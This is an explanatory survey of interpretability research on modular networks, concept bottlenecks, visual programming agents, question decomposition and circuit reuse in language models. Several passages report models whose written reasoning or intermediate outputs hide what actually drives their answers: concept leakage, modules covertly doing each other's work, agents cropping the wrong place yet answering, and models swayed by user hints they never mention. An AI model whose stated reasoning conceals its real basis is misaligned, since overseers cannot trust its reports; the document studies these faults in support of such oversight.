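Partly following a skill may be worse than ignoring it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that opened a skill with runs by the same model on the same task without one. Below an overall compliance score of about 0.5, the agents with skills completed less of the task than those without, and above it they completed more. They suggest that an agent can commit to the prescribed tools or format and then fail to finish the procedure. Poor performance could also cause low compliance, because a run that goes wrong early will leave many of the required steps undone.

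Cheng and colleagues tested whether different skill files lead to different results. For each of 23 tasks, they gave agents five alternative published skills, one at a time, in three set-ups. In 42 of the 69 combinations of task and set-up, all five skills had the same pass rate. This measure is coarse, with only three attempts per skill, and agents can behave differently even when their pass rates are equal. In the recorded runs, agents skipped instructions, adapted them and supplied steps that the skills lacked. For example, one skill for medical data could convert a result only if the agent already knew its units, so the agent had to work them out itself.

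The same skills can also lead to opposite outcomes in different models. In a task about scheduling exams, the supplied skills favoured integer programming, which states the problem as equations and hands them to a solver. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three attempts without these skills, in one case by gradually improving a rough timetable. With them it ran out of time on all three, in one case after it made a mistake in the equations and then struggled with the search. GPT-5.5 had the same skills and passed every time. In one run the solver stopped early, and the model switched to a simpler method that the task allowed. Someone reading only the skills would have expected both models to use integer programming, and would not have foreseen either result.

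Skill files are more useful for locating a mistake afterwards, when a reader can compare them with the record of the agent's actions. In one SkillsBench task, the agent had to find the mass of an object in a 3D scan. A self-written skill listed the coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In two runs the agent used the script without checking it and gave a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was correct. As with a faulty definition of `square`, a person could trace the error to one assumption in the file and correct it there. Whether the assumption was an error is debatable, since the benchmark's maintainers changed the test ten days later to accept millimetres as well.

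## Neural module networks and question decomposition: does each part do what its name says?

A neural module network's written program determines which parts run and in what order, whereas an agent can open a skill file and then do something else. But each part is itself a small neural network, named for what its designers hoped it would learn to do, which may not be what it learned.

### How a neural module network answers a question

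Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced the design for questions about images. A parser works out the grammar of each question and converts it into a short program, and a separate network carries out each step. "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes:

```
measure[is](
    combine[and](
        attend[red],
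        re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

Suppose the image is a three-by-three grid with a red square in the top middle cell and a blue circle in the centre. Most modules produce a heatmap of the image, and ideally the heatmaps would be:

```
attend[red]   attend[circle]   re-attend[above]   combine[and]
0 1 0         0 0 0            0 1 0              0 1 0
0 0 0         0 1 0            0 0 0              0 0 0
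0 0 0         0 0 0            0 0 0              0 0 0
```

The third heatmap is the second one shifted upwards, and the fourth keeps only the cells that both the first and the third mark. One mark remains, so `measure[is]` answers yes. If the square were blue, the first heatmap would be empty and the answer would be no. (The *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) lists `attend` under the name `find`, which is also its name in the work below.)

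A neural module network uses the same `attend[dog]` module to answer both "Where is the dog?" and "What colour is the dog?" For one large set of questions about photographs, Andreas and colleagues assembled 1,995 modules into 66,549 different layouts. They built this reuse into the design, whereas LEGO-Prover hardly ever reused its lemmas.

The modules start with no particular skill and are trained together, using only the final answers. Andreas and colleagues stress that a label such as `cat` is a notational convenience, and nothing in the design makes that module recognise cats rather than couches. They relied on reuse to produce the right behaviour, since a `cat` module that marked couches would cause wrong answers to many questions.

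The module network answered 90.6% of questions about simple coloured shapes correctly. A network without modules scored 65.3%, barely better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). When trained only on shorter questions, the module network still answered 89.7% of the longest ones correctly. However, it had the parser's help, which the other network lacked.

On photographs, the advantage shrank to one percentage point (55.1% against 54.1%). The modules alone scored 42.7% on a development set, below the 48.8% of a network given only the question. The full system therefore combines the modules with a question reader, which can predict that a bear is brown without using the image, so each answer depends partly on information that bypasses the modules.

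### Measuring whether modules do their jobs

Andreas and colleagues inspected examples and found that the colour detectors and shifts behaved as expected on the coloured shapes. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked modules systematically. In their visual task, a network decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The program for "All the dogs are black" counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers:

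```
equal( count(find[dogs]),
       count(filter[black](find[dogs])) )
```

In one example there were two dogs, one of them not black. The network correctly answered "false", but `find[dogs]` had missed a dog. Subramanian and colleagues explain that `find` was doing some of the filtering that `filter` was meant to do. If `find` marks only the black dog, exact counts of dogs and of black dogs are both one and the answer is "true", so a later module was presumably compensating for the missed dog.

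To measure such behaviour, they had experts draw the correct boxes around objects for every step of 536 examples. They also supplied the correct programs, so that any mistakes would be the modules' own. An object detector proposes candidate boxes in each photograph, and a module gives each box a probability. The measure treats a probability above 0.5 as a selection, and a selected box as correct if it overlaps enough with one that an expert drew. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

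F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are three dogs and `find[dogs]` selects four boxes, two of which each cover a different dog, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F₁ is 0.57. The highest possible average F₁ was 0.89, because the detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | – |
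| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules, counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same counter, each module sees only its own words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Same counter, modules practise their own jobs first | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same counter, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

With the flexible counter, the module network was almost as accurate as the network without modules, but its modules mostly did not do what their names describe. The flexible counter could examine the image itself, so it could reach the right number even when `find` and `filter` marked the wrong boxes. A counter that only adds up probabilities depends on those marks, so training has to improve them. However, this summing counter makes other mistakes, such as counting twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The third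 counter, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore unlikely boxes and merge overlapping ones.

The second remedy is to represent each word without the rest of the sentence. Otherwise, the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, which leaves `filter[red]` with nothing to do. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. When the researchers hid the rest of the sentence, it found them.

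They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on a separate dataset that records where objects are. Together, the remedies raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half the possible score, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Faithfulness also varied by object. `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71 and `find[safety pin]` averaged 0.05, so a reader of the program would have good reason to trust the first but not the second.

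Making modules more faithful need not reduce accuracy. In a second task, answering questions about written passages, Subramanian and colleagues measured faithfulness with an error score (lower is better). When they corrected some modules' outputs directly during training, the error fell from 11.2 to 6.5 and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. When they instead gave a network an `extract-answer` module, which can answer a whole question in one step, the answer score rose from 60.8 to 63.5, but the faithfulness error also rose, from 6.9 to 9.5.

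They also tested whether faithful modules cope better with unfamiliar combinations. On photographs, faithful modules did no better, and the least faithful network tended to do best. On text, networks trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" were tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Correcting module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, but the corrections also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates, so faithfulness may not explain the whole gain.

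### How information passes between modules unseen

Joint training adjusts every module to improve the final answer, without restricting what the numbers passed between modules mean. Suppose `find[dogs]` gives a black dog a probability of 0.95 and a white dog 0.6. The next module can learn to treat 0.95 as "black", in which case `find` has done the work of `filter`. A person looking at the output would see two correctly identified dogs and no sign of this. Subramanian and colleagues' score would not detect it either, because it only checks whether each probability is above 0.5.

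Concept bottleneck models have the same problem. The first part of such a model predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and the second part uses them to predict the species. People can read the concepts and correct a wrong one to see how the prediction changes. Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the answers worse.

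Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a task where they knew how much the concepts could reveal. The model had to say whether at least two of three independent facts were true. Given the correct values of only two facts, a model could reach an AUC of at most 0.875 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). A jointly trained model with only those two named concepts reached 0.999, so it must have encoded the third fact in their values.

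Training the parts separately did not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognise the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell from its two output probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. Since neither concept was ever true of these digits, the second network should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%. The probabilities reflect how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, so they contain information about which digit it is. When the parts are trained separately, the first is not trained to send extra information to the second, but the second can still use any that the first's outputs happen to contain.

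Rounding each concept to yes or no removes most of this information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats models with rounded concepts and separately trained parts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry more information than expected.

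Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of why leakage matters. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may encode that information in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects the value would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

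One measure of leakage is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the answer than its true value does. A model can also score low because it doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measure to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, while another design scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

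*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and often necessary, since real lists of concepts are rarely complete. In a bird-recognition test with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%, and its concepts were about as accurate. The larger model's training included a penalty for answers that were still wrong after the true concepts were filled in, and correcting its concepts improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without the penalty.

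This is good evidence that people can still change such a model with the expected effect, but not that they can predict its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers when the concepts are incomplete, but this seems too strong. If the second part of a model receives only the concepts, a person who knows them can work out its answer, whether or not the answer is right, but they can't if that part also receives 500 unnamed values.

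### VisProg and ViperGPT: modules with training of their own

Designers can also avoid joint training by using modules that already work. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, did this in VisProg, where the language model GPT-3 writes a program that calls on 20 ready-made modules, including a face detector and ordinary Python routines. ViperGPT, by Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, has a language model write ordinary Python. To work out how many muffins each child can have, its program does roughly this:

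```
muffins = find("muffin")          8 boxes
kids    = find("kid")             2 boxes
answer  = len(muffins) // len(kids)     4
```

Surís and colleagues say that this guarantees faithfulness by construction. They are right about the counting step. Python's `len` only returns the length of the list it receives, so it can't use the picture to correct a bad list, as the flexible counter could. No one has trained `find` and `len` together either, so training can't have produced a hidden code between them.

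The guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside `find`, or whether the program suits the question. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 of VisProg's answers to questions about photographs and found that the most common fault was a wrong program, which affected 16% of the answers. In a preliminary evaluation of visual programs, *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58% of errors to the programs' logic. People can at least locate these faults, because they can see every intermediate result.

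People can also use VisProg's record of its steps to improve its results. After reading the record, they reworded their instructions, for example asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". The F₁ score for finding and naming objects rose from 63.7% to 75.7%, and success at editing images rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. Nobody tested how much rewording would have helped without the record.

Some modules can do so much on their own that the program shows little about how the system reached its answer. ViperGPT can send a picture and a question to BLIP-2, a complete question-answering network rather like the `extract-answer` module. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, found that ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on open-ended questions when BLIP-2 was its only module. On multiple-choice questions, it did better with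 BLIP-2 alone.

Khandelwal and colleagues also examined ViperGPT's average lead of 8.7 percentage points over BLIP-2 on two benchmarks. ViperGPT's designers had chosen a different set of modules for each benchmark. When Khandelwal and colleagues supplied the full set every time, ViperGPT scored 0.8 points below BLIP-2. Most of the gain therefore came from people selecting the right modules for each task, not from breaking questions into steps.

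Modules that were trained separately may later be trained together. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) further trains VisProg's visual models on programs that call up to four of them in sequence. Training through whole programs could again lead modules to do something other than what their names describe, so their outputs would need checking afterwards.

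Newer visual agents choose each tool as they go. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which crop photographs to look for small objects. The cropping tool does what its name says, but an agent can crop the wrong place and still answer correctly, because it also has the full photograph and may guess from the answer options. GPT-4o judged whether the crops contained the target. When DeepEyes answered correctly, at least one of its crops contained the target only 57% of the time, and for Pixel-Reasoner the figure was 43%.

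Hou and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards right answers, or any use of a tool, without checking how the agent used the tool. Their agent, CodeV, also earns a reward when a crop shows something relevant. It used the tool faithfully much more often, with no loss of accuracy. But the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing, and a crop that contains the object doesn't prove that the agent used the crop to answer.

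### Splitting a question into separate contexts

Language models can also divide a question themselves. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its steps before answering. Each step can draw on everything already in the model's input, including things it may not mention, such as a hint from the user.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to restrict the information each step can use. When asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions, one about each band. Fresh copies of the model, each given only one subquestion, answer 1996 and 2004. The model may then write further subquestions that use those answers. Finally, it receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and replies yes.

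The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes and answers subquestions in a single context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model related to Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
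| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Answering subquestions in separate contexts therefore kept about a third of the accuracy that chain of thought added, but it made the final answer depend more on the written steps and less on the user's suggestion. When the model answered the subquestions in a single context, it relied on them more than on ordinary reasoning, but the user swayed it even more easily.

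The planted-mistake test may be somewhat unfair to chain of thought. After inserting the mistake, the researchers let the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning. If the model noticed the mistake and corrected for it, the test would count the model as ignoring its reasoning. The suggestion test doesn't have this weakness, and it shows more directly what separate contexts achieve. Separate contexts don't entirely remove the influence of the user's suggestion, perhaps because the model sees it again when writing the final answer.

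*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the distinction precisely. Suppose a model should work from a starting fact to an intermediate result, and then to an answer. If someone changes only the intermediate result, the answer follows the changed result in stepwise reasoning but still follows the starting fact in skip-step reasoning. The model cannot skip the intermediate result if it produces the answer in a separate context that omits the starting fact.

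In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw their model mention the user's suggestion. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the answers the hint had influenced, compared with 39% in earlier work by Chen and colleagues. The newer test used more obvious hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement, so the model may not have improved.

The effect on accuracy may also depend on the task. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined several tasks in one prompt, using only tasks that models had solved in all three separate attempts. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that need little reasoning, and running out of context did not cause the drop. Some drop is likely even if combining tasks does no harm, because a model that solves a task three times may still fail it later. But if combining tasks also causes mistakes,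 giving each part of a problem its own context could make models more accurate on some long problems.

Splitting a question into subquestions can remove information that a step needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model sometimes generated subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and repeated them when it got no answer. Larger subquestions would avoid this but would leave more room for unseen reasoning. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes the best size for a subtask as an open question and notes that current methods choose it by rule of thumb.

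## The Picbreeder skull: one image from two differently organised networks

Subramanian and colleagues had to judge modules from a sample of photographs, because nobody can display a `find` module's output for every possible photograph. People can see everything that a much smaller kind of network does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these smaller networks, which draw the same skull but compute it in very different ways.

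### Networks small enough to see whole

Each network produces one image. It takes the position of a pixel (the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre) and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 positions, so the picture shows the network's response to every input.

The same method works for each neuron inside the network. Recording a neuron's activation at every pixel and colouring low values red and high values blue gives a picture of the neuron's whole behaviour. This would be impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of just ten tokens.

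The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more favourites, and the site made the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that generated those favourites. The networks started small and grew, because the site occasionally added neurons or connections as well as changing weights. Visitors could publish an image for others to continue from, and nobody set a target. The surviving records cover 9,758 published images, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026).

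To make the second skull, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then kept this layout, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the network to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps the copy looked identical to the original. The two networks have the same layout but different weights.

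### Fractured and unified representations

Suppose a network has to draw two eyes, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Let `bump(u)` be 1 when u is close to 0 and 0 otherwise, and let |x| be x without its sign. Here are two ways to do it:

```
unified                     fractured
m    = |x|                  left  = bump(x + 0.5)
eyes = bump(m − 0.5)        right = bump(x − 0.5)
                            eyes  = left + right
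```

Both versions draw the same eyes. But changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the first version moves both eyes outwards, while changing either 0.5 in the second moves only one eye.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same work. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if the weight that moves an eye also bends the jaw. A network with both faults has a fractured entangled representation. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and independent concepts stay separate. The researchers compare a fractured entangled representation to code full of copied and pasted logic, and a unified factored one to software that defines each function once, as with `square`.

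Fracture and entanglement can occur separately. In the experiment by Csordás and colleagues, the networks that learned addition twice were fractured but only slightly entangled, because deleting one adder did little harm to the other.

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, as nearly all deep learning does, tends to make its representations both fractured and entangled. Kumar and colleagues don't think this is inevitable with gradient descent, and they expect evolution towards a fixed target to have the same problem.

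### What the pictures and sweeps show

In the evolved network, the neuron pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and mostly stay that way. Some neurons apply a bell curve, which gives the same value for x and −x, and anything computed only from symmetrical pictures is also symmetrical. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct pictures, because many of its neurons just carry an earlier result forward.

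The trained network's neurons show an irregular, finely detailed patchwork that doesn't resemble a skull. The image's two sides become symmetrical only in the final output, after 12 layers.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image at each value. In the evolved network, varying one weight opens and closes the mouth and varying another makes the skull wink, and the picture remains a skull throughout. In the trained network, varying a weight produces distortions with no obvious meaning and usually breaks the symmetry. The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem from side to side, while a weight that resizes the trained apple also changes its stem.

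*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this kind of difference as agreement under observation and disagreement under intervention. Either network can be used to predict or check the skull's pixels. But someone who wants to widen the mouth can do it by changing one weight in the evolved network, and would have trouble finding a way to do it in the other.

### Why the difference might matter

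Kumar and colleagues argue that networks can perform equally well and still differ in ways they expect to affect generalisation, creative work and further learning. A network that stores a principle once can apply it to cases with little training data, while scattered fragments of it may each cover only the cases they were learned from. A network that represents symmetry can produce variations of a face that are still faces. A network with separate arithmetic for calculus and physics would have to learn any improvement twice.

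The skull experiment doesn't test generalisation, because training used every pixel and left no unseen inputs. Nor did the researchers train either network on a second image. The sweeps show only what lies close to each network's current weights, so they are indirect evidence about creativity and learning. If almost every small change ruins the skull, a useful change may be hard to find. But gradient descent adjusts many weights together, and may find routes that single-weight sweeps miss. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a forthcoming report, by two of the researchers behind the skull comparison, that unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones. That result would be more direct evidence about learning.

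### The conjecture about large models

The evidence that language models are fractured comes mostly from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten instead of nine. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not do the same for an ape's hand. Kumar and colleagues infer that these models had separate procedures for tasks that should share one.

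That inference is weaker than the evidence from the skull. A model with a single adder would also get the animals wrong if it passed the adder the wrong numbers, and Csordás and colleagues suspected that this kind of routing is hard to learn. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but it could have one procedure for everything or just more procedures that work. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute from behaviour, because wrong answers are taken as support for it even though right answers wouldn't be evidence against it.

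Sheppard and colleagues cite newer evidence for and against the view that language models are well organised internally. Other researchers have found orderly geometric patterns inside the models for counting and the days of the week, which suggests that the models are well organised on those topics. But GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models might be well organised on topics with plenty of training data and fractured elsewhere, but have not tested this.

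In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) argues that deep networks often understand their subjects, because they capture real regularities and predict reliably from them. He thinks this understanding usually consists of fragments that work locally, with few principles that the network reuses widely. On that view, fracture limits a network's understanding without making it fake, whereas Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter".

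### How good is the comparison?

Three images are a small sample, and people had already singled them out as successes. But Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that Picbreeder networks commonly give separate control over features such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem. The evolved networks in the comparison are therefore probably typical of Picbreeder.

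The task may not be typical, because the target images came from networks with bell curves and sine waves, so a tidy solution using those functions was certain to exist. When Kumar and colleagues trained networks with only ReLU, a common function that turns negative sums into zero, the neuron pictures were still disorganised. But they had no evolved ReLU network for comparison, so this result doesn't show that a tidy ReLU skull is possible.

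The trained network might still be modular, but along directions that cut across neurons, which would make it look disorganised neuron by neuron. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by redrawing the pictures along the directions in which each layer's activations varied most, and the pictures became only slightly tidier. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one still broke up. These results make a hidden modular organisation less likely, although random directions would probably miss the meaningful ones if there were only a few.

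The choice of test may favour the evolved skull. Picbreeder made each new generation by randomly changing weights, and people continued from networks whose offspring looked interesting. Over many generations, this favours networks that still give recognisable images when their weights change, which is very close to what a sweep measures. Gradient descent optimised only for matching pixels. The sweeps reveal a real difference between the networks, but Picbreeder partly selected for good results on them.

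The order of discovery may also explain some of the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps, then began to resemble a face, and later a skull. Each stage could reuse the one before, like Hora's subassemblies. In earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and got networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that people's freedom to change direction mattered more than the use of evolution.

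Kumar and colleagues also judged the pictures and sweeps by eye. They chose which sweeps to print, though they tried to pick representative ones and published the full set. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced this judgement with a score. They altered each non-zero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. The measure is crude because a weight that does nothing also passes.

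Do and colleagues used the score to test whether gradient descent could find better-organised networks. They repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures nearly duplicated others in the same layer, then retrained what was left. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining pictures were clearer and more often symmetrical. Networks pruned this way scored above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on all three images, so it mattered which connections remained. The best number of layers also differed for each image.

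Kumar and colleagues wondered whether training one network on many skulls would force it to represent symmetry only once. Do and colleagues fitted one network to three images, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and found that this destroyed the organisation they had obtained with a single image. But those three images have much less in common than a thousand skulls would, so Kumar and colleagues' suggestion remains untested.

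### Training networks to be regular

Sheppard and colleagues tried to produce this organisation directly, by adding a second network called a unified factored organizer. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. In one version, the input is a single neuron's picture and the organizer has only two numbers in which to store it. Regular pictures are easier to rebuild than irregular ones, so the main network trains to minimise

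error on the task + λ × error in rebuilding its activations

where λ sets how much regularity counts. Suppose λ is 0.1. A network with a task error of 0.010 and a rebuilding error of 0.50 scores 0.060, while one with errors of 0.012 and 0.20 scores 0.032. Training would favour the second, even though it draws the image slightly less accurately.

An organizer that learned to rebuild every picture might adapt to the irregular ones and stop discouraging them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore trained it only on the parts it already rebuilt best.

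On the butterfly, the successful networks had more symmetrical neuron pictures than a network trained in the usual way. Both main examples drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well, and the results varied with the random starting weights. In one version, many neurons had nearly the same picture. A network can repeat a regular piece many times, so regular pictures alone do not make a representation unified. The researchers again judged the pictures by eye and did not report weight sweeps, which would show whether one weight now controlled both wings.

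They then used arithmetic to measure the effect on learning. The task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 5 / 2 = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half. Such networks often memorise the training problems quickly but start solving new ones only much later, which is known as grokking. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, usually makes grokking happen sooner.

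The table gives the median number of training steps before the transformer solved 99% of the new problems. All eight runs succeeded except where the table lists fewer.

| What the organizer rebuilds | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organizer) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One neuron's activations across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | – (1 of 8) |
| One attention link across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
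| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |

With weight decay, the organizers made learning 2 to 12 times faster in training steps. Without it, the largest speed-up was 114 times, although two of the eight runs in that set-up failed. These figures exclude the organizer's own computation, so the saving in total computation is smaller. The researchers tuned the organizers by trial and error. They also chose a level of weight decay at which learning took about 100,000 steps, and another level might have given a different speed-up.

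Some of the benefit didn't depend on the organizer learning. An organizer with fixed random weights reduced the median to 41,000 steps when it rebuilt a layer's neurons and 33,000 when it rebuilt a layer's attention. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that squeezing every problem through the same two numbers may itself encourage a common method. Organizers that learned selectively did better than both the fixed ones and those that learned from everything.

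This is the best evidence so far that pressure towards regular activations helps a network learn, but the transformers without an organizer also solved the new problems, only more slowly. The researchers did not test whether the faster networks could learn a second task more easily. They suggest that training a model to be easier for another network to compress could make it both more capable and more interpretable. In the arithmetic experiments they measured only capability, and a person may still be unable to interpret a pattern that an autoencoder can store in two numbers.

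## Circuits shared between tasks in language models

Researchers can't check a language model's components on every input the way they can with the Picbreeder networks, so they usually pick a narrow task and look for its circuit. If a model contains something like the helper `square`, the same components should appear in the circuits of several tasks and do the same job in each.

### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

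The usual method compares two inputs that differ in one detail but need different answers:

```
A:  Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to
B:  Matthew and Robert were at school. Matthew gave a ring to
```

The next word should be "Matthew" in A and "Robert" in B. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both sentences and saves the activations. They then run B again, but replace one attention head's output with its output from A. If the model becomes more likely to predict "Matthew", the head carries information that the choice depends on.

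The model gives every possible next word a score. Suppose Matthew's score is 3 points above Robert's on A and 3 points below it on B. If swapping one head changes the difference on B from −3 to −1, the head has restored

(−1 − (−3)) ÷ (3 − (−3)) = 2/6

or a third of the difference between the two runs.

An attention head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these effects by holding later heads at the values they had before the patch, except those whose response the researcher wants to measure. Working backwards, researchers first find the heads that act directly on the answer, then the heads that act on those, and so on.

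Testing each component in a separate run is slow, so newer methods estimate all the effects at once. They multiply the difference between a component's two activations by the answer's sensitivity to that component. If an activation is 2 units higher on A, and each unit adds about 0.3 to Matthew's lead, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two such methods, EAP-IG and RelP, measure sensitivity differently.

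### Two tasks, mostly the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied path patching to GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. They began with the task about names, whose circuit other researchers had already worked out in a smaller version of GPT-2. It has three main steps:

- Some heads detect that a name, such as Robert in sentence A, appears twice.
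- Inhibition heads use this to turn later heads away from the repeated name.
- Mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now Matthew.

In the second task, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to answer a question about the colour of one of them. The circuit again starts by detecting a repeated word, here "pencil", and ends with mover heads that copy the answer. In between, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

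The circuits for the names and colour tasks contain 32 heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. The other seven are three content gatherers in the colour circuit and, in the names circuit, three inhibition heads and a "negative" mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Circuits for other tasks shared much less with these two. Only 4 of the 18 components for choosing a later year were also in the colour circuit. Of the 16 components for naming a country's capital, 4 were in both original circuits, and all four were mover heads, as Merullo and colleagues had predicted.

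The researchers then used the names circuit to repair the colour circuit. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours, but often the wrong one. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers made these heads and the negative mover attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so this doesn't measure what the model could do unaided. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that head would lower the wrong colours' scores in any circuit. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the names circuit predicts. Because the heads interacted the same way in both tasks, Merullo and colleagues interpret them as a reusable procedure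 for choosing among alternatives.

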